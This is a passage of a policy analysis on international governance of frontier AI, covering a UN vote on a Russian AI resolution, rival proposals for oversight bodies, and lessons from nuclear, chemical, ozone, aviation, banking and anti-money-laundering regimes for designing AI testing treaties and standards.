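Days later, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russia's account in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives 42. The UN's figure fits the turnout better, because it brings the total to 183 countries, and 183 and 184 took part in two other votes at the same meeting.

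The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development. It opposes a monopoly by a few states and companies, asks for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. Russia sponsored it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ*. None of the published summaries mentions a limit on frontier models or a duty to test them.

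Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western countries had used pretexts to delay important decisions, especially on sharing technology. The countries that opposed the draft gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had properly discussed the subject. Canada, also on behalf of Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

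The vote is poor evidence of how many countries support a role for the UN in AI, because many of the governments that rejected Russia's draft had voted in February to appoint the scientific panel. Some countries also had reservations that matched neither side's position. Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027.

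The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. If it passes, it will be a recommendation, so no government or company will have to change what it does.

### Two other routes to an international body

In September, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, issued the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). Neither the United States nor China appears to have signed.

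The absence of the United States and China matters most for testing. Finland can require tests of models that companies develop or sell in Finland, and EU law already requires much of this testing. But Finland cannot make an American developer test a model it uses only inside its own laboratory. Incident reporting is a more realistic place to start, because the signatories could share what they learn about attacks on their own territory without American or Chinese consent.

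An institution could also begin without the United States and China, by setting standards and training evaluators. It would help governments that cannot test models themselves, but it could not confirm that an American or Chinese laboratory was staying within a limit unless that laboratory's government gave it access.

China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a public good for the international community. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its seat (Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*). In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). It is unclear whether those countries belong to the new organisation.

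The organisation's stated purpose combines two tasks that may attract different members. Many countries would join to get models, training and computing power. Far fewer might accept an organisation based in Shanghai as a judge of frontier safety, for the same reason China would distrust one based in Washington. No published safety tests or inspections by the organisation have come to light, so its value for managing frontier risks currently rests on what it says it intends to do.

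### Why governments want different things

The United States objects to global governance of AI partly because of who would do the governing. In February, the American representative Lauren Lovelace said that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to promote controlled, surveillance-based societies, according to WTOP. She also said that the United States wanted to speed up innovation and would work with countries that shared its values. According to the United Nations record, the United States also objected on grounds of sovereignty and argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

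The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable in a body where every state has one vote. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that the United States could veto, such as the MIRI draft, or to inspections that both powers negotiate directly. Trump's other reason would apply to that agreement and those inspections too. He told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI and wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

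American policy does show some concern about danger, however. Bessent has criticised AI companies that warn of a 10% risk of catastrophe while asking the government to protect them from liability. The administration prefers arrangements with one rival that cover a few serious risks and leave it free to decide how fast American companies move.

China wants rules centred on the UN, arguing that they would give every country a voice and prevent a monopoly. This approach also serves China's interests, because its diplomats work closely with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and broad rules would constrain the leading American companies at least as much as Chinese ones. In his reported remarks, Xi called for human control and cooperation but did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. Without such an offer, it is hard to tell from China's support for global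 rules which limits it would accept.

Middle powers are the states other than the United States and China with enough market size or expertise to influence AI rules. They have less control over the technology than those two countries but are exposed to the same failures. Most cannot set standards and check results alone, so they want an outside body to do it. President Macron told the Assembly that countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also said that France intends to compete in building frontier models, which gives it a reason to resist limits that would keep the current leaders ahead. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, condemned a race "with no ethical boundaries" in which a few companies bypass the UN.

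Macron has gathered some support for voluntary commitments. He told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, compared with six states on the Canadian list two weeks earlier, though the two lists may have been counted differently. He would make access to markets conditional on agreeing to the Call's principles.

For many poorer states, the most immediate problem is that they lack AI, or the means to judge whether it works safely for them. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in February, asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Cuba argued similarly in support of the Russian draft and added that developing countries need a role in creating the technology as well as regulating it.

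This concern with access can conflict with limits on frontier AI. Zambia, which has no frontier developer, would see a treaty that denied advanced chips to non-parties very differently from China. But the two aims also overlap. A November brief from the UN panel found that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Countries that can test models in their own languages would get more useful AI and could find failures that American and Chinese developers miss.

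All of these groups have shown some interest in sharing information about incidents. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel, the Finnish and Norwegian initiative calls for shared reporting, and Guterres wants countries to learn from one another's near misses. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that international action may be most achievable in this area.

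Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could name the offices that will run the channel and set a threshold for using it. Neither step would require giving the UN new authority or slowing either country's developers.

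## What treaties and standards achieved in other fields

Governments have used treaties and standards to manage other dangerous technologies for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The findings of the broadest study of treaties are discouraging.

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every study that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They kept 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of 82 in a meta-analysis. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team analysed 53 treaties.

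The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A Z above about 2 means chance alone would rarely produce a result that large.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for ignoring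 them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or similar body could penalize or expel a member. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the theory that a state needs a reason not to cheat, and it suggests that AI agreements that rely on disclosure alone may not be effective. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests that this is because members exchange benefits, which gives each an interest in the others' compliance.

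Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also did better. The synthesis left out treaties between just two countries, so it offers at most indirect evidence that a deal between the United States and China would work.

### How far to trust the synthesis

A Z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than the effect's size. Suppose a study estimates that one treaty cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and that another cut it by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points. The first has a Z of 4 and the second a Z of 1.5, although the second may have cut pollution far more. Hoffman and colleagues themselves warn that a single overall effect for such different treaties "is not informative".

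Researchers also struggle to tell whether treaties caused the changes they observe. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join may already have planned to change. Most ratify a treaty once and never leave, so researchers have only one change per country to study. For the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with mixed results and examines whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect. Nearly every country belongs to that treaty, so there are few non-members to compare with. When a study finds no effect, the treaty may have failed, or it may have worked in ways the study could not measure.

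The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. The team did plan the comparison in advance, listing enforcement among the features to test in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. However, the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the definition Poirier gave Nautilus requires a specific sanction or consequence from a legal authority.

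Averages also hide how a treaty works, and for that the individual cases are more useful.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors count fuel rods and containers, measure their contents and compare the results with the declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 sites.

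IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and to do so within a month if the material could go almost directly into a bomb. That threshold may be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an estimate that a state with medium technical ability could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 3.5 kilograms of plutonium.

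The worst failure of nuclear inspection resulted from limited access rather than poor measurement. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but covered little more than a quarter of the site. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what they found after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its nuclear sites. One supposed transformer factory had an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. When guards refused inspectors entry to a military camp, two of them climbed a water tower and saw nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment out through a back exit. Iraq later admitted to having almost 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

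Earlier inspections had checked what Iraq declared but not whether the declaration was complete. The IAEA already had the legal authority to look further but had not done so in practice. Its board confirmed that authority and in 1997 approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. The protocol is optional, and by June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA. For 46 countries without one, the agency would conclude only that their declared material was in peaceful use (Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024)).

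CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That qualification matters because countries can leave the treaty, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Inspectors had already found inconsistencies in its declarations, and the IAEA had reported it to the Security Council in 1993. The inspections worked, but other governments could not agree on a response strong enough to stop North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006.

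Iran is the current test of nuclear inspections. It declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also hasn't let them return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that June. More strikes followed in a war that began in February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but inspections there stopped afterwards. Strikes on data centres, which the MIRI draft permits as a last resort, could also lead to a loss of inspections.

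AI chips resemble uranium in that inspectors can count them, and even fewer companies supply the most advanced ones. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since inspections began. If it fell to a third each year, as the MIRI draft assumes for training compute, the 8-kilogram threshold would have to fall to 33 grams after five years. AI models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied over the internet. Governments could give up nuclear weapons while keeping nuclear power, whereas a limit on frontier training would forbid products that companies want to sell.

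### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

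States spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of biotechnology companies. The first objection was serious because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and someone who destroys a stockpile can grow a new one from a single vial. Even in Iraq, where UN inspectors had far greater powers than the draft offered, experts did not conclude until 1995 that the country had an undeclared, full-scale biological weapons programme. At that point Iraq could not account for 17 of 22 tons of weapons materials, according to the Washington Institute.

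A ban on AI research would have much the same problem. Large training runs, however, are easier to police than germs, at least until better algorithms make them small enough to hide.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, which shows that regular checks can work in a large commercial industry with trade secrets.

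Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The accused state therefore cannot block it alone, whereas the United States or China could under the MIRI draft. No state has requested a challenge inspection. The procedure may deter some cheating, but governments seem reluctant to risk a false accusation or a retaliatory request.

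Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. As in Iraq, the declared weapons material was destroyed, but the declaration was incomplete. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a small penalty for a government fighting to stay in power.

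The chlorine attacks are the closest parallel to misuse of a general-purpose AI model. Water companies need chlorine, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon but leaves the substance legal. Countries gave up their old chemical weapons stockpiles more easily because the stockpiles had no commercial use and many had little military value left, whereas a frontier model may be both commercially valuable and dangerous.

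### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to *Lessons for COP30*, it has phased out 98% of them worldwide. UN-backed scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

So many countries joined partly because the protocol barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. Each country that joined left those outside with fewer trading partners. Since 1990, a fund financed by richer countries has also provided more than $4 billion to cover the extra cost to poorer countries of switching to substitutes.

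Members can also tighten the limits quickly. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adjust the schedule for a chemical already on the list, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. The adjustment normally binds every member six months later, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

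An AI treaty with the same rule could lower a compute threshold within a year. It is much less certain that the United States or China would join a treaty that let other members outvote them on that threshold.

The ozone problem was also easier to solve for reasons unrelated to the protocol's design. In the 1980s, the US government estimated that protecting the ozone layer would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it over $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that countries would have made most of the first cuts voluntarily. Their argument does not explain the near-complete phase-out that followed, or why poorer countries took part, but it implies that the treaty was not responsible for all of the cuts.

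Industry also had substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell them. A frontier developer could fall back on existing and specialised models but would have no substitute for the next general-purpose one.

Scientists could check compliance with the ban on CFC-11 by measuring the chemical in the atmosphere, without visiting factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. A secret AI training run could not be detected this way because it leaves no such trace in the air.

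### Aviation standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets technical standards under a treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention. Its Council adopts standards for aircraft, pilots and airports by a two-thirds vote, and these take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. A country that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO, so that other countries know how its rules differ.

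A country can therefore depart from a standard, but other countries need not recognise its aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these fall below ICAO's minimum requirements. ICAO has also audited its members since 1999, and on average they have implemented about 70% of what it checks. The United States and the European Union run their own assessments and can restrict airlines from countries that fail.

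Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, radar and training would have produced an unknown share of this without the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Barnett and Reig Torra also estimated that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times the risk in the safest group. ICAO's standards apply to both, but some countries lack the inspectors and money to carry them out.

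Frontier AI resembles aviation in having few leading manufacturers and products that cross borders. But authorities can ground an aircraft when it lands, whereas a model can work over the internet. Crashes are public and kill the airline's own customers, so companies and regulators both want to prevent them. With AI, the developer may be the only one to notice an incident, and the victims may not be its customers. Engineers can also test a wing with far more confidence than anyone can test a frontier model.

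### Bank capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has no treaty behind it and no legal authority. In 1988 it nevertheless agreed on a minimum for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and so required $8 million in capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so $100 million of them required $4 million. Loans to the governments of rich countries required none.

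American and British regulators started the process in 1987 by agreeing on a joint rule for bank capital, which put pressure on countries whose banks wanted to operate in New York and London. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard through their own laws. The average capital ratio of major banks in the rich countries of the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though markets and national regulators also contributed to the increase.

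Banks soon learned to hold riskier assets within each category or move them off their books. The 2004 version of the rules let large banks use their own models to calculate the risk weights. Many banks that met the minimum in 2007 needed rescue a year later, and the committee then tightened the rules. AI developers that write their own risk thresholds could similarly choose ones that make their models look safer than they are. Developers could also find ways around a rule based on a single number, such as training compute, much as banks did.

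Competition can still delay new rules. The European Union has twice postponed part of the latest package, largely because the United States had not adopted it and European banks feared losing business.

Of these fields, banking changes at the pace closest to AI's. It also has powerful companies with better technical knowledge than their regulators. But before supervisors agreed on the standard, they already had access to banks' accounts and could measure losses in money. Governments also knew they might have to pay for a failed bank, which gave each of them a reason to enforce the standard at home.

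### Money laundering and the grey list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations describe how governments should stop criminals from hiding money, but they are not legally binding. Experts from other countries assess each government's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses can go on the "grey list" while it fixes them. The most serious cases, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, are on the "black list".

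Much of the pressure comes from banks, which may charge customers in a listed country more or turn them away. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt the required laws against terrorist financing. By the FATF's own count, 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory rules in place by 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

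The effect on crime is much harder to find. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money. A government can pass the right law and rarely use it, just as an AI developer can publish a safety framework without changing its practices.

A list of countries with weak AI testing could put similar pressure on governments whose companies need foreign chips, cloud services or customers. It would have less effect on the two countries with the most frontier developers. In 2016, the FATF's assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. One poor rating is not enough for a listing, but few foreign banks could have stopped doing business with the United States even if it had been listed. Frontier testing also still lacks an agreed method of assessment, which the FATF had.

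### The features AI shares with each field

| | Countable physical material | Few suppliers | Substitutes for what the rules restrict | Commercial value of what the rules restrict | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Chips, but not weights or ideas | Yes, for chips | Existing and specialised models | Very high | Very fast |
| Nuclear | Uranium and plutonium | Yes, for enrichment | Other sources of energy | Moderate | Slow |
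| Biological weapons | No, cultures regrow | No | Other weapons | None for weapons, high for the equipment | Fast |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | No, many plants | Other weapons | None for old stockpiles, high for the industry | Slow |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Moderate | Slow |
| Aviation | Aircraft | Yes, for large aircraft | Safer designs and practices | High, but safety helps sales | Slow |
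| Banking | No, but accounts show capital | Large banks dominate | Safer assets, more capital | High | Fast |
| Money laundering | Cash, but not most transfers | No | Legal business | High for criminals and some banks | Fast |

No field matches AI in every way, so a proposal that copies a whole institution will usually copy something unsuitable. Some proposals would model an AI agency on the IAEA, for instance, but the IAEA's methods fit chips much better than they fit research. The ozone treaty's trade rules might suit the concentrated chip supply chain, but the treaty's success also depended on cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

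### What famous cases can hide

People remember these seven cases because something dramatic happened. Most agreements attract no such attention, and few are studied statistically. Hoffman and colleagues analysed 53 of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist, or about one in 4,700. *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly gives 250,000 as the number they analysed. Researchers also tend to study treaties for which data are available. Trade is one of the easiest subjects to study because governments have long measured it at the border.

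High compliance can also be a misleading sign of a treaty's success. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. On that view, a treaty with a perfect record may have required less change than one with a poor record. Secret violations also make compliance look higher than it is. The Soviet programme would have counted as compliance until the defector revealed it.

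The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases is a reason to be cautious about using Montreal as a model. Like Montreal, it had binding limits and help for poorer countries. It also had a formal penalty, under which a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* counts it among the treaties that did less well than those on trade and finance. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitutes at the time, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and left before the penalty could apply.

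## Designs that combine treaties and standards

Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits without renegotiating the treaty. Under several similar proposals for frontier AI, states would accept a duty and a separate body would write and update the technical details. The proposals differ mainly in what happens to a state or company that refuses.

### A short treaty with a technical body

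In the simplest design, the treaty covers only what should rarely change: which dangers it addresses, what states must do about them and who may amend the details. A technical body writes the tests and thresholds in an annex. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order and the California bill vetoed in 2024 all split the work this way. As Scholefield and colleagues point out, each let an agency revise the compute threshold.

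The treaty can also leave open what counts as evidence. For example, it might require a "safety case", a structured argument in which a developer identifies the hazards and shows that the risk stays below the regulator's limit. Today the evidence would mostly be tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Later it might include mathematical proofs, which would not require amending the treaty.

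This flexibility matters more the faster abilities grow. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, report that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months, so in t months they grow by a factor of

2^(t/5).

That is a factor of about 1.5 in three months, 5 in a year and 150 in the three years that ISO normally allows for a new standard. Even the yearly conference that Miotti and Wasil propose for revising their compute limit would be slow.

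AI safety institutes are one option for staffing the technical body. The researcher Kristina Fort, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, thinks the institutes could write standards faster than ISO's AI committee, though with less legitimacy. If the treaty is meant to bind China, the institutes' Network would also have to admit China before writing the treaty's annex.

Drafters must also decide what happens if the parties cannot agree on an update. If the old test stays in force, a government whose companies have learned to pass it gains by blocking a new one. If it expires and nobody may release a model above the threshold until a new test is agreed, a government that is behind in AI development gains by blocking. A compromise would let the experts' version apply for a few months while governments negotiate. The MIRI draft does this for urgent changes, but only for 30 days.

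### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing common rules through trade. An International AI Organization would write standards for national regulators. Before certifying a country, its assessors would check whether the country had passed the required laws and whether its regulator could enforce them.

For example, a country might have to license all models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer. Small countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

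Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In the stronger version, a country must adopt these bans to be certified. States usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing violators to others, which weakens enforcement. Here the bans would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

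*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that would stop countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. This looks easier to enforce than a ban on products made with uncertified models, because a customs officer can count chips but cannot tell whether an engineer used such a model to design a car.

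A group of willing states could begin without a treaty, because each would act through its own trade law. A country that lost trade might complain to the WTO. Trager and colleagues expect the trade bans to survive such a complaint if they reduce the risk and no milder measure would be enough. Governments could also invoke the WTO's national security exceptions.

Certification protects trade secrets better than international inspection because American officials would examine American companies and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones. But the assessors would judge the regulator's system as a whole, so they could miss a lenient decision about one important model. The scheme also depends on the largest markets taking part. Trager and colleagues warn that if one of them left, other countries might stop making the bans a condition of certification, and the scheme might not survive.

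### Access to a shared market

Middle powers could put pressure on developers without American or Chinese consent. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined market depend on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they also want these countries to share testing facilities, monitor incidents together and agree on red lines for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

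A common standard would make the condition easier to accept. If all the members recognised the same test, a developer could pass it once and sell throughout the group, instead of satisfying each regulator separately.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in these countries. A test that delays sales there by a month costs it about $0.8 billion, so it will probably comply. If the group also demanded a six-month wait before the developer's own staff could use a model, the developer would have to choose between the $10 billion and half a year's lead over its rivals. Given how much developers spend to stay ahead, it might well choose the lead. The group would have no leverage over a model that the developer never meant to sell.

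Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls pursuing such leverage unrealistic and argues that safety advocates in these countries should work on making the use of AI go well at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* calls a collective effort crucial but recommends a modest one that preserves choice and bargaining power. The group's one advantage besides its customers is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but using it against American companies would invite retaliation.

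The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models provides a list of possible members. Hindustan Times names the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa among the call's first 22 signatories, and more than 30 leaders had signed by late October. They gave up little by signing, but a government that enforced the condition might have to keep a popular model from its own voters and businesses.

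### Testing a model before the company uses it

To compare the designs, consider how each would handle one rule: an independent evaluator must test any model above a capability threshold before anyone outside the team that built it, including the developer's other staff, may use it.

A developer cannot know that a model is above the threshold without testing it. One solution is to run a cheap screening test at fixed points during training and set an alarm level somewhat below the threshold. Scores on the reading test in the Network's pilot varied by more than nine points depending on the instructions, so if the threshold were 50%, the alarm level might be 40%. A model that scored 42% on a screening test of hacking skills would then set off the alarm.

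Under a treaty alone, the developer's government must prevent wider use of a model until an evaluator has run the full test in the annex. If governments wrote that test two years ago, its tasks may have leaked into the training data, or may be so easy that every new model scores above the threshold. If the developer refuses to admit the evaluator, only its own government can stop it. If that government does nothing, the other parties can protest or suspend their own duties under the treaty.

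A standard alone may provide a more recent test and clearer instructions, but the developer decides whether to use them. A developer that refuses may lose a certificate or a customer, but neither loss matters much for a model that is not yet on sale.

In a combined design, the treaty could create the duty and give the evaluator a right of access. A technical body could keep the test up to date, and certification could be used to penalize governments that do not enforce the rule.

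| | Treaty alone | Standard alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | Governments, in an annex | A standards body, with many company experts | A technical body, within limits that the treaty sets |
| Who gains access to the model | Evaluators whom the developer's state accredits | Evaluators whom the developer invites | Accredited evaluators, on terms that the technical body specifies |
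| What happens on refusal | The developer's state must block wider use; other states can only put pressure on that state | The developer may lose a certificate or contract | The regulator blocks wider use; if it does not, its country can lose certification and access to chips |
| How the test changes | Governments amend the annex, at best yearly | The standards body revises it, often over about three years | The technical body revises it every few months, unless governments object |
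| What a non-party can do | Ignore the rule | Adopt or ignore the standard, like anyone else | Adopt the test and apply for certification, or go without chips and trade |

The evaluator would examine a developer's most secret product before release. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to leave routine benchmark tests to private auditors and give tests for critical risks to public bodies whose staff have security clearances. Existing laws give few practical details. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens, writing for the audit research group AVERI, objects that such rules demand security and privacy with little guidance on how to achieve them. A technical body could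 provide that guidance by specifying the room and equipment for the tests and the records an evaluator may take away.

Even a treaty combined with technical standards would not reveal a developer that skipped the screening test and quietly let its engineers use the model. Catching that would take computing logs, auditors inside the company or a whistleblower.

### Bargaining inside the technical body

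A technical body that can keep a company's model out of use will attract political pressure. Trager and colleagues note that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern. The leading AI states have no such common interest in who may build frontier models. A government might press for a test that its own companies pass and a rival's companies fail, and defend the choice on technical grounds.

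Secrecy makes such pressure hard to resist. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, if that reason would reveal how to build a better model. The other members would then have to decide whether the state was protecting a secret or an industry. States with weaker AI companies may also join to learn secrets, as some countries are believed to have done at the IAEA.

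The choice of board members can reduce these problems but not remove them. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. An AI body could do the same for the leading AI states, which would give them a reason to join. It could give other seats to countries without frontier developers and to independent experts.

It also helps to ask the experts narrow questions. Finke considers a council that would estimate the overall chance of catastrophe and finds that governments might reject its answer because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently or because some are more cautious than others. Experts can settle whether three laboratories get the same result from the same test, but how much risk to accept is a political choice, and governments will bargain over it whichever body the treaty assigns it to.

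### What companies may agree among themselves

Developers could adopt some of these rules before governments act, but competition law limits what they may agree to. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law contains a similar ban. Agreeing on how to score a hacking test is unlikely to break either law, but agreeing not to release any model before a certain date looks like a cartel restricting supply, even if the purpose is safety.

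American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse for limiting competition. An association of engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

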